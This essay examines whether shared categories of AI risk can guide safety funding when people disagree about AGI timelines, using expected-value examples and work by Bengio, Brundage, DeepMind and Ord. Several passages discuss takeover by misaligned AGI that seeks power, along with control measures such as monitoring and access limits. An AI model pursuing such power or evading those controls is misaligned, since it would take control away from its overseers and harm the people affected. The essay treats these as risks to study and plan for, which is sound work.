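In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio argues that experts can agree about some major risks even if they disagree about how probable various outcomes are. He says human extinction, for example, would be so catastrophic that it requires special attention, "if only to make sure that" its probability is tiny. One expert might put that probability at one in ten and another at one in ten thousand, and both could accept his argument. But "special attention" could mean a single careful study or a crash programme, so they would still have to settle how much to spend.

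A better test of premise 2 came in November 2025, when two groups with opposed views of AI's future published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, of *AI 2027*, had median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

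All five agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that the misalignment category already has members, even though they don't expect strong AGI soon. The two sides disagree about how to control its most dangerous members. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think solving alignment is essential because other ways of controlling AI will fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other methods.

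One weakness of the test is that both sides also expected the next few years to look much the same. All five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors had moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. That change gives neither side a reason to take misalignment off the list, but it could make it harder for them to agree about what governments should do.

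Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical step and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. Such an agreement suits cases where the deeper dispute won't end soon and practical action is urgent. Stix and Maas count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the achievements of this approach. But because nobody has examined the underlying disagreement, nobody knows which future question will break the agreement. They also warn that people may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should be responsible, when they need something as definite as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

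Short headings carry the same danger. Ruth and Colin may both accept "misalignment" while Ruth is thinking of a takeover and Colin of a chatbot that flatters its users. Written definitions and sample cases would help, but it is still unclear whether different people would sort the same cases the same way. Slattery and colleagues say they have not run a formal study of this for the MIT taxonomies.

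Some evidence supports each side. The 74 documents behind the MIT repository include 13 about large language models and four about AGI, and the team could sort risks from both kinds under the same headings. But one team made these judgements, and its members were not chosen for having opposed timelines. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the 24 MIT subdomains in a survey of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two subdomains, one for weapons and one for dangerous capabilities. Two people who agreed on the date of AGI could still file that case differently.

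Premise 2 fails when a heading includes a judgement about probability or timing. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for creating a separate category of "speculative risk" and giving it low priority. Calling a risk speculative makes a claim about the evidence for it, so people with opposed forecasts will disagree about what belongs in that category. They can more easily agree on "misuse" because it describes who does the harm and leaves open how likely the harm is.

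### Whether an empty category is a false one

Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away may object that "AI takeover" is an empty category, and that a good list of risks would have no empty categories. There has never been an AI takeover, and on this view nobody now alive will see one.

Medicine deliberately keeps some headings that have no current cases. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but the disease still has a code in the current international classification of diseases, for surveillance, according to CISMeF's *Smallpox* entry. UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk, also keeps a profile of it. The heading describes what would count as a case, so that a doctor who saw one could report it, without implying that anyone has the disease.

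A heading on a list of AI risks also implies that the harm could happen. Someone who expects AGI in three hundred years accepts this, and only someone who thinks AGI is impossible has to reject the heading as false. Bengio answers that objection by defining AGI as a level of ability, regardless of what goes on inside the machine.

"Disease X" is a closer comparison than smallpox, because doctors had centuries of smallpox cases to describe. The term stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. It is one of nine entries on the list in the World Health Organization (WHO) document *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts*. WHO includes it to encourage research that would help against many pathogens, including an unknown one, so even a category with no known cases can attract funding. Unlike AGI, however, Disease X has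 precedents. COVID-19, SARS and MERS are on the same list and were all new to medicine within living memory, so WHO has good reason to expect another new disease.

An empty category is therefore no objection to the weak conclusion. But someone who expects a category to stay empty for three centuries has good reason to spend little on it now.

### Whether the risks stand or fall together

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to persuade governments not to race each other to AGI. They list five catastrophic risks, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and argue that the five rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If they are right, premise 2 avoids the objection that anyone who doubts one heading must doubt them all.

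| Risk | What it depends on, besides large gains in AI ability |
|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AGI | AGI has aims that conflict with human values and seeks power to pursue them |
| Misuse of aligned AGI | A person or group controls AGI that obeys them and can use it to dominate everyone else |
| Preventive war | A state believes that a rival's AGI would let the rival dominate it, and attacks first |
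| Accumulating disruption | Shocks from AI weaken institutions faster than they recover, until they collapse together |
| Gradual takeover by aligned AGI | Competition leads people to hand more and more power to AI that does as they intend |

If Colin thought alignment would be easy, he would cross out the first risk and keep the other four, since none of them requires the AI to be misaligned. He might even worry more about misuse, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is more useful to a malicious one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the possibility that evidence against one risk is evidence for another.

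The five overlap somewhat. Misuse and preventive war both involve a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. Later in the same paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would give anyone such a lead, since rivals might be only slightly behind or steal the model. If so, misuse on that scale becomes less likely. Preventive war is less affected, because it depends on whether governments believe AGI would give such a lead.

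Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that all five risks depend on large gains in AI ability. They assume those gains because their opponents do too. Nobody can assume them in a dispute about timelines, because Ruth and Colin disagree about when the gains will come.

Suppose there is an even chance of large gains over the next ten years. Each of the five catastrophes has a 10% chance of happening if the gains come, independently of the others, and no chance if they don't. Each catastrophe then has a 5% chance overall, and the chance of at least one is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 20%.

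If Colin learns that one of the five will not happen, his estimate for each of the others falls only from 5% to about 4.7%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about that kind of news. But if he learns that the large gains won't come within ten years, all five estimates fall to zero.

The calculation is too simple, because some of the risks on the list don't require AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping a state find its enemy's submarines, by spreading small autonomous drones, or by shortening the time commanders have to decide. They also point out that the same type of catastrophe could happen long after AGI arrives, for example if the first AGI is safe and a later, stronger system is not. Colin therefore has reason to keep all the headings but give them different dates.

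The independence claim protects the list from disputes about how a catastrophe would happen. But a dispute about when AI becomes powerful enough to cause one can still change every probability on the list at once, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to base a budget on it.

### Who the list is useful to

Slattery and colleagues give a good example of the confusion that categories should reduce, according to premise 3. "Privacy risk" can mean that a model reveals personal details from its training data, or that a government uses AI to watch its citizens. An engineer and a civil liberties lawyer could spend a meeting on "privacy" without noticing that they meant different problems. The two problems also need different remedies, since filtering the training data would not stop a government from watching people through cameras.

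The MIT team also suggests that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design, and that auditors build their tests around the seven domains. It suggests that regulators match remedies to causes, with technical standards for the 42% of recorded risks that come from an AI system's actions and training requirements for those that come from human decisions. This matching makes sense, but the percentages are a poor guide to where regulators are most needed. They count entries in documents, not harms, so one risk that ten papers mention counts ten times.

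A list can also help people assign responsibility. Saeri and colleagues asked experts who was responsible for each of the 24 risks, and defined responsibility by who is able to deal with the risk, who ought to, and whose inaction would allow the harm. Those questions are hard to answer about "AI risk" in general but manageable for fraud or environmental damage.

The categories alone are not much help to a foundation with one grant to give. It might have three applications: one to screen orders for synthetic DNA, one to study how models behave when nobody is watching, and one to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. The foundation can file these under misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, but to choose between them it needs to know how likely and how bad each harm is, how much difference its money would make, and whether the work would finish in time.

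Saeri and colleagues began from this problem. They found that researchers had made few systematic attempts to rank AI risks, although resources are finite. To rank them, they had to add things that the MIT headings don't contain, including a severity scale and a five-year window. The window meant they had to consider timing once the list had to guide a choice.

The foundation's complaint refutes the strong conclusion, but the weak one still holds for users such as an incident reporting office, which can do most of its job with good headings.

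An auditor who has to check a lending model by Friday needs specific requirements, which general risk categories don't supply. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme built for AI audits, links its categories to laws and standards such as the EU AI Act. Knowing when AGI will arrive would not help this auditor, so a list of risks can be too vague to use for reasons unrelated to timelines.

People can also make progress without a shared list of risk categories. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how one team tried to reconcile the competing taxonomies, gave up on finding a universal one, and used a working set of categories to propose limits for unacceptable risk. The team still saw "immense benefits" in a standard taxonomy, because it would make risk reports easier to compare. It wanted that taxonomy to reflect how much risk different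 countries, cultures and organisations will tolerate, which may be as hard to agree on as a date for AGI.

### Whether people can find gaps without a forecast

Premise 4 is that people can use a classification in all these ways without agreeing on a date. Finding gaps seems to be the safest example. Slattery and colleagues compared existing taxonomies with their own 24 subdomains and found that the average taxonomy covered eight. Only 7% covered multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. AI welfare, the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, appeared in two of the 74 documents.

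This counting doesn't require a forecast, but a low count is only a gap if the subject deserves more attention. For example, no taxonomy has a heading for bad gardening advice from chatbots, and none needs one. Slattery and colleagues think multi-agent risks and AI welfare deserve more attention because AI systems are becoming more autonomous and more connected, which is a forecast without a date.

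The same problem affects their finding that most recorded risks arise after an AI product's release and few before it. They say the right division depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not collect. Colin may see nothing wrong with the small share before release, but if Ruth expects AI companies to automate their own research within a year or two, she may find it alarming, because the most dangerous systems might do their damage inside the company.

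Responsibility can also depend on the date. Being responsible for a risk partly means being able to do something about it, and Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up. A new international agency could be responsible for preventing a takeover on Colin's timeline, but on Ruth's the responsibility would fall to whoever already has the staff and legal powers.

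Premise 4 is therefore too strong, but some gaps do not depend on anyone's view of AGI. The Eticas scheme includes a comparison of laws, standards and other frameworks, which shows that only those written specifically for AI agents cover agents well. A company that already uses agents has reason to fill that gap this year. Saeri and colleagues found another gap when they asked experts to rate the severity of risks to AI welfare. None of the ten kinds of harm on their scale was harm to an AI system, and the experts struggled to answer. Including the AI welfare category exposed a fault in the survey, which its designers could fix without deciding when AGI will arrive.

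The weak conclusion still holds because it requires only "many" of the uses, not "all". The strong conclusion fails because a funder has to decide which gaps are worth paying to fill, and Ruth and Colin have real reasons to disagree about that.

### How far diseases and natural hazards are a fair comparison

Other fields classify dangers whose dates nobody knows. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), produced by 330 authors and reviewers, sorts 281 hazards into eight types, from geological to societal. A city can use the entry for earthquakes without knowing when the next earthquake will happen.

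In the Maldives, according to the UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), people first matched local names for hazards to the international definitions. They then reviewed the hazards using disaster statistics and projections of future risk, chose which needed further analysis, and used the results in a national strategy for 2024 to 2030. They used forecasts to set priorities among the hazards, but not to agree on their names.

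Medicine separates the two jobs even more clearly. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* gives doctors a common set of codes for illnesses and causes of death. WHO keeps a separate list of research priorities, whose nine entries it chose for their epidemic potential or for the lack of treatments and vaccines. WHO says the list doesn't predict which disease will cause the next epidemic.

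Both comparisons support the weak conclusion but not the strong one, because the data people collect with these classifications is what makes them good guides to spending. Countries have used the ICD to compare causes of death for more than a century. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on measles can look up how many people catch it.

AI harms that happen often can work in the same way. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database holds over a thousand cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes and biased hiring. If these cases were sorted under consistent headings, researchers could see which kinds of harm are becoming more common. They will never build up a similar record of AI takeovers, because the first could be permanent.

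The comparison with natural hazards also fails because the rules used to list those hazards would exclude many of the AI risks that people argue about most. UNDRR and the International Science Council originally listed a hazard only if it had a measurable place and time, and if people had measures available to prevent it or respond to it. They left out hazards that combine or trigger one another, and complex human processes in which no single hazard stands out. Most systemic AI risks are of this kind, and it would be hard to show that takeover has a measurable place and time.

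A classification of diseases can also be updated after a new disease appears, as when WHO activated emergency codes for COVID-19 and doctors began recording cases under them. People may not be able to add a category after an existential catastrophe, so the category has to exist before there are any cases. With no cases to count, a funder has to rely on someone's estimate of the risk, and an estimate of the chance of takeover in the next ten years depends heavily on when that person expects AGI.

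## Whether the same safety work is worth doing on most timelines

A funder wouldn't need to estimate when AGI will arrive if the same projects deserved money on every plausible timeline. Ruth and Colin could go straight from a list of risks to a budget, and the strong conclusion, that a classification can guide spending before anyone agrees on a date, would be true after all.

### Brundage's case

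Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, defended this idea in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He accepted that timelines matter and that some people should study them. His claim was that better forecasts would change people's plans less than they expect, because most of what they should do is the same either way. He listed work that people should get on with as fast as they can, whenever AGI arrives:

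- improving the norms for publishing AI research
- assessing and managing the risks of AI systems more rigorously
- getting developers to coordinate, so that each doesn't have to reinvent the same safety tests
- bringing capable, well-intentioned people into companies and governments
- starting serious regulation
- doing basic safety and policy research

Much of this work helps with both current and future AI. A company that tests its current model well prevents harm from that model, and its staff learn how to test the next one. Brundage makes a similar point about raising awareness, arguing that by 2022 AI could already do enough alarming things that a campaigner could win over a student or an official without mentioning AGI.

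He also draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's answer, in Brundage's summary, was to govern step by step with reversible measures.

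Brundage doubts that good forecasts would solve half of the dilemma by letting officials act while change is still easy, as supporters of timeline research might argue. His doubt comes from his time at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at handling language and generating images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but this didn't help them prepare all that much. They still had to examine each system once it existed, and he thinks nobody could have anticipated some of the risks they found. They also had to coordinate with other organisations and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

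The example shows that people can't work out from a date which safeguards a system will need. But the forecast in it looked two years ahead and was about products that Brundage's own employer was helping to build. People also use timelines to decide whether they have time to train the experts who will examine those systems, and his example hardly tests that use.

His other evidence is that, in about a decade of working in AI policy, he had seen few cases where a more confident timeline would have helped much, beyond persuading people to take AGI seriously. He admits this is the vaguest of his reasons. It is also hard to tell from his experience whether forecasts are useless or nobody has yet had one good enough to act on.

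Brundage concedes that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, and he limits his claim to "a more reasonable range of possibilities". In 2022 he could set aside one year as an extreme case. After METR's November 2026 report, several forecasters gave at least a one in three chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. A careful planner now has to consider the one-year case.

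He also said he would change his mind if he saw several historical cases in which timeline research had led people to revise their plans sensibly, in ways that the evidence already available couldn't have justified. Realistic examples of different timelines leading to substantially different policies would also count, as would signs that timeline research greatly helps other valuable work.

### How Brundage's own advice changed

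Brundage partly retracted his argument in October 2024, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He still thought that many policies were fairly independent of the exact timeline. But he now believed that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. He compared this with the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. On this view, a forecast can be useful even if it doesn't change which policies are best, because it may determine whether a government acts.

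Two months later, in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he wrote that AI would almost certainly be better than people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He urged readers who could improve AI governance to act immediately or within months, rather than prepare for influence they might have years later. Protecting models from theft became his top priority, and he wanted comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025.

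Brundage's advice included regulation and government expertise in both 2022 and 2024, but his view of policy research changed. In 2022 he recommended basic policy research regardless of timelines. By December 2024 he wanted fundamental research only on what to do once superhuman AI exists, and he thought there was no time for thousands more papers on the immediate steps. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 would have had no reason to give up those papers. This looks like the kind of example he had asked for in 2022, where a realistic difference in timelines leads to different recommendations.

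### A reply that divides the future at 2030

A critic who replied soon after Brundage's 2022 post agreed with much of it but thought that a difference of more than a couple of years in timelines should change people's plans, especially in AI governance. To show this, the critic compared AGI in roughly 5 to 10 years, before about 2030, with AGI in 15 to 20 years or later, and stated a confidence level for each recommendation.

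| Strategy | More promising if AGI arrives | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage a security mindset in the companies building AI | Before 2030 | 85% | Few companies could build AGI so soon, so it is easier to reach them all |
| Recruit senior researchers and highly motivated young people | Before 2030 | 80% | They can contribute within a few years |
| Work on how companies govern themselves | Before 2030 | 75% | Later there will be more companies, and governments will have joined the race |
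| Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public | Before 2030 | 60% | Publicity could draw governments into the race sooner |
| Build a broad community of people who care about safety | After 2030 | 90% | New recruits may take many years to do their best work |
| Build an AI safety community in China | After 2030 | 80% | Chinese developers have time to catch up |
| Coordinate with national governments | After 2030 | 65% | Governments will be more interested and may be building AGI themselves |

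The 90% for community building is the critic's confidence that it is more promising on a long timeline than on a short one, not the probability that it will work. Another reader objected that such figures don't show how much better the strategy becomes, which is what a funder most needs to know. Someone could be 90% sure that community building is slightly more valuable if AGI comes late, and still give it the same grant on either timeline.

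In the critic's best example, the field badly needs a certain kind of organisation, but the only available founders are good rather than ideal. A funder should probably wait a couple of years for better founders if AGI will arrive after 2030, but back the available ones if it will arrive before then. The risk and the project are the same in both cases, so the funder can't use a list of risk categories to decide.

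Some of the other recommendations depend less on when AGI arrives than they seem to. The critic meant the advice against publicity to apply only while governments knew little about AGI. Governments have since heard a great deal about it, so the advice no longer applies, even for people who still expect AGI before 2030.

The critic was also 70% confident that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before 2030, since campaigns for new laws usually take years. One reader pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which would require risk management, documentation and human oversight from companies that provide general-purpose AI. According to CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*, the Act took over three years to pass, but officials had started early enough for it to apply before 2030. A similar law begun in December 2026 would probably not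 pass until 2030. So slow work can still be useful on a short timeline if it began early enough.

### Planning with a whole distribution

Other readers objected that the comparison treats a timeline as a single date. One argued that moving a median forecast by two years changes the chance of AGI by any particular date by only a few percentage points. This reader thought it better to ask which strategies would help if AGI arrives in 2030. A planner can then weight the answer by the chance of that happening.

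Shifting a forecast by two years changes its probabilities more when the forecast is concentrated in a short period. Ord gives about 20% to arrival by early 2031 and 50% by 2038, so the shift would change the probability of arrival by a given date in that period by eight or nine points. Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 has 35% within a single four-year presidential term, so the same shift would change the probability by about 17 points, which is enough to reverse a close decision.

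The reader was most worried about risky projects that make sense only to someone certain that AGI is near. If it isn't, they may do more harm than good. The critic agreed that large funders should plan for the full range of dates, but thought this was too much for one person or a small organisation, who would do better to aim to solve their part of the problem by a chosen year. That works if different organisations choose different years, but if they all choose 2030, nobody will be preparing for 2040.

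In 2025 a campaigner for an indefinite pause on frontier AI development argued that people should mostly stop discussing timelines, because a plan worth pursuing should survive most changes in the forecasts. People had abandoned projects that would have peaked around 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They believed that only work finished by their median date for AGI would count. That is a mistake even if the forecasts are right, since half of the probability lies beyond the median and a project can do some good before it peaks.

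The campaigner's example of a robust plan is a pause, which governments could impose at whatever level AI had reached. A pause would make sense whether AGI was two, five or ten years away, but if AGI were sixty years away, pausing now would give up decades of benefits while preventing little danger for most of that time. The plan seems independent of timelines mainly because its supporters already believe the danger is close. A commenter pointed out that many of the people with the most power to act don't believe this, and that forecasts based on evidence had helped to get governments' attention. Brundage had reached much the same view by 2024.

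### Protections a company could use at any time

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine their four areas of risk with stated assumptions about how AGI will be developed, including that its timeline is uncertain. They consider AI that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they call a timeline short if such AI is developed before the end of the decade.

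They give two reasons for being uncertain about timelines. One is that forecasts made by different methods disagree and keep changing. Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2052 in 2020 and 2040 two years later. In 2021 Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, using only the track record of comparable developments and not modelling how AI works. The other reason is that technological forecasting has a poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. A review of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of other people.

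Shah and colleagues conclude that a developer needs an "anytime" approach, with protections it can put in place quickly if they become necessary. They therefore concentrate on methods that fit the way companies already build AI. Against misuse, a company can train a model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, restrict the most dangerous abilities to vetted users and protect the model from theft. Against misalignment, it can use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, and limit what the system can access.

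They leave out slower research that might eventually make AI safer. This includes agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and behave, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification.

This approach depends on a view about timelines, even though it doesn't name a year. Shah and colleagues find AGI by 2030 plausible, and they choose which research to cover on that basis. Someone who was sure AGI couldn't arrive before 2045 would have much less reason to leave out slower research.

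How likely early AGI must be to justify preparing for it depends on what the company gives up by doing so. Suppose it can fund one of two projects. The first would remove 10% of the risk from AGI whenever AGI arrives. The second would remove 30% but takes ten years, so it is worthless if AGI comes sooner. If *p* is the probability of AGI within ten years, the second project removes 30% × (1 − *p*) of the risk on average. It is the better choice if *p* is below two thirds, so showing that early AGI is "plausible" isn't enough to justify choosing the first.

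Shah and colleagues have a stronger case than this calculation suggests, because a company that might build AGI by 2030 must have some protection ready when it does. They also say that slower research deserves investment, and present the anytime approach as the right main strategy for a frontier developer. That strategy covers one company's share of the work, and a foundation that funds university research could reasonably choose differently.

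A protection that is ready today can also go out of date. Shah and colleagues assume that AGI will come from methods like the current ones, and they say they would have to rethink their plans fundamentally if a different approach took over. The longer AGI takes, the more time there is for that to happen, so on Colin's timeline some anytime protections may be obsolete before anyone needs them.

### Ord's portfolio

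In his Forethought essay, Ord proposes dividing safety work between early and late arrival of AGI. He would give early arrival somewhat more than its probability warrants, because people will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more to insure against early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far and be betting on early arrival instead of just insuring against it, though he isn't sure because it is hard to see everything they are working on.

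In case AGI arrives late, Ord wants more projects that take five years or longer to produce results, such as founding a research field, building an organisation, finishing a PhD, training students or rising through a government department. Such projects can grow far beyond the original effort. Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to those in the poorest countries, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Allan Dafoe told Ord ten years ago that he was trying to found a field called "AI governance", Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

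Both examples are successes that Ord picked with hindsight, and plenty of new organisations never grow. The examples show that slow projects can have very large payoffs, but not how often they do.

His example of a book shows how to adjust a project's value for when AI might arrive. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a slow project is worth *V* when it finishes in time and nothing when it doesn't, its expected value is *V* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that AI arrives first.

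On Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, *p* was a little over 50%, which leaves the book with less than half its value. If *p* were 90%, the book would have to be ten times as valuable as a project certain to finish in time. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time, because the best option is often several times as good as the next. That guess depends on his own fairly long timeline, and far fewer slow projects would be worth doing on Ruth's shorter one.

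Ord adds another reason to favour immediate work. He expects many more people to work on AI safety and governance later, so each person's contribution may count for more now. He thinks this advantage sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

Preparing for late arrival also means preparing for a different world. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, other companies may lead AI, and China may make far better chips. Forethought's essay therefore advises people planning for this case to spend less effort on approaches designed around today's leaders and companies, and to consider policies that have no chance now.

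A portfolio would let Ruth and Colin cooperate without agreeing on a date. If each has a separate fund, Ruth can pay for quick projects and Colin for slow ones, but the overall balance then depends on who has more money. If they share one fund, they have to agree on how to divide it, which means settling how likely early arrival is.

### Which work depends on the date

The best evidence that some work does not depend on timelines is the joint Asterisk essay, whose five authors disagree by decades about when strong AGI will arrive. They all want independent auditors to test frontier models, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for very rapid AI progress in secret.

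Two policy studies from 2026 recommend similar measures. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, calls an investment robust if it is useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a very different technology. Its examples include the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build up the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate AI later, without imposing heavy rules yet.

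These recommendations still depend on some assumptions about timelines. Winter and Bullock's first listed assumption is that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. They also identify policies that make sense only on particular timelines, such as imposing strict safety requirements now if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't. Waiting is risky even if AGI is not close, because better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up.

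Agreement on these measures also leaves open how much to spend on each. The Asterisk essay's five writers still want to know which future is coming and are working together on measurements that would help show it early.

The table sorts some of this work by what it could achieve if it started in December 2026.

| Work | If AGI arrives in 2030 | If AGI arrives in 2050 | Does its value depend heavily on the date? |
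|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new models for dangerous abilities | Useful | Useful | No |
| Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | Useful | Useful | No |
| Protecting models from theft | Useful | Useful, though it will need updating | No |
| Hiring technical experts into government | Useful if they start soon | Useful | Somewhat |
| Passing a law as large as the EU AI Act | Probably too late | Time to pass it and correct it | Yes |
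| Founding a research field | Mostly too late | Could grow for two decades | Yes |
| Research on formal methods | Probably too late | Could make AI much safer | Yes |
| Backing good but not ideal founders | Better than waiting | Worse than waiting | Yes |

The work in the first three rows can produce benefits within a year or two and helps with AI that already exists, so its value depends little on when AGI arrives. Ruth and Colin can agree that all of it is worth doing.

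People with different timelines may agree that some safety work is worth doing and still disagree about whether to fund it first. Suppose that testing new models is worth 10 units of good whenever AGI arrives, and that founding a research field is worth 2 units if AGI arrives in 2030 and 30 if it arrives in 2050. If Ruth gives the early date an 80% chance, the new field has an expected value of 7.6 units to her, so she should fund testing first. If Colin gives it a 20% chance, the field has an expected value of 24.4 units to him, so he should fund the field first, even though he values testing as much as Ruth does.

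## How the arrival date can change which risk comes first

Ruth and Colin funded different projects first, and the same arithmetic applies to risks. If work against one risk does the most good when AGI arrives early, and work against another does the most good when it arrives late, two people who expect different arrival dates can agree on every category and still rank them in opposite orders.

### Probability times leverage

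This objection depends on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the real one. To value work on a risk, a planner multiplies the probability of each possible arrival date by the leverage the work would have on that date, then adds up the results:

value of the work = Σ (probability that AGI arrives at date *t*) × (leverage of the work if it does)

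A risk taxonomy contains neither of these numbers, and a forecast contains only the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues give this limitation of forecasts as one reason officials have made little use of them. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, an unlikely arrival date can be the best one to plan for. Someone who gives early AGI only a 20% chance should still plan for it if their work would do more than four times as much good in that case as it would if AGI came late.

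### An invented example

Suppose a foundation can make one grant, to prevent either AI takeover or concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country or the world. Takeover counts as misalignment and concentration of power as misuse, regardless of when AGI arrives. The values below are invented and use arbitrary units.

| Grant to prevent | Value if AGI arrives early | Value if AGI arrives late |
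|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10 | 3 |
| Concentration of power | 4 | 8 |

If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the takeover grant is worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 7*p*. The concentration-of-power grant is worth 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 5/11, about 45%. Takeover comes first if *p* is higher than that, and concentration of power comes first if it is lower.

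Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives early, so she values the takeover grant at 8.6 and the other grant at 4.8. Colin puts the chance at 20% and values them at 4.4 and 7.2. They accept the same categories and the same table, but they rank the grants differently because they disagree about the date. The strong conclusion, that spending can be decided without settling timelines, therefore fails in this case. The weak conclusion, that risks can be categorised without settling them, is unaffected.

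If early and late arrival are equally likely, the takeover grant is slightly better, at 6.5 against 6. If the foundation could learn the date before choosing, it would fund takeover work in the early case and get 10, and fund work on concentration of power in the late case and get 8. The average is 9, so knowing the date would raise the expected result by 2.5, more than a third of the original 6.5.

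If the late values were instead 5 for takeover and 3 for concentration of power, takeover work would be worth more whether AGI arrived early or late, and therefore at every probability of early arrival. Ruth would value the two grants at 9 and 3.8, and Colin would value them at 6 and 3.2. They would not need to agree on the date for this decision, because knowing it would not change the ranking. This is a stronger claim than Brundage made for his robust actions, which he did not rank against everything else.

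Both versions use the same categories. In the first version, each risk comes first on at least one of the dates, while in the second, takeover comes first on both. Anyone who says that timelines decide the order has to show that each risk comes first on some date. Showing that leverage changes with the date isn't enough, because in the second version takeover work loses half its value if AGI arrives late and still comes first.

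### What a better forecast is worth

No forecaster can tell the foundation the date for certain, so the gain of 2.5 is an upper limit. If new evidence moves the foundation's estimate from 50% to 60%, the foundation makes the same grant and gains nothing. If the evidence moves the estimate to 40%, the foundation switches grants but gains only 0.6, because the two grants are almost equally good near the crossing point. The loss is greater when the error is large. By Colin's estimate, he would lose 2.8 of a possible 7.2 by following Ruth's ranking.

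In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) found a similar pattern using a more detailed model of when a funder of AI safety should spend its money. Cook compared two forecasts of AGI, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder that was nearly certain of the 2039 forecast would do about 40% better if it became nearly certain of the 2027 one and changed its spending to match. A funder that switched from 2027 to 2039 would gain about 20%. These are relative gains in the time-discounted chance that AGI goes well, so a 40% gain would raise a 10% chance to about 14%.

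Changing the probability of either forecast by less than ten percentage points gained the funder almost nothing. All these figures depend on Cook's guesses about, for example, how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, and they concern when to spend, not which risk to spend on. They still suggest that Ruth and Colin have more to gain from arguing about whether AGI is five or twenty years away than about whether it is five or six.

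### Two models that reverse the order

In 2015, almost everyone thought AGI was much more likely to come late than soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that early arrival might still deserve more work. The paper compared "AI soon", meaning roughly human-level AI within twenty years, with "AI later", meaning within the five decades after that.

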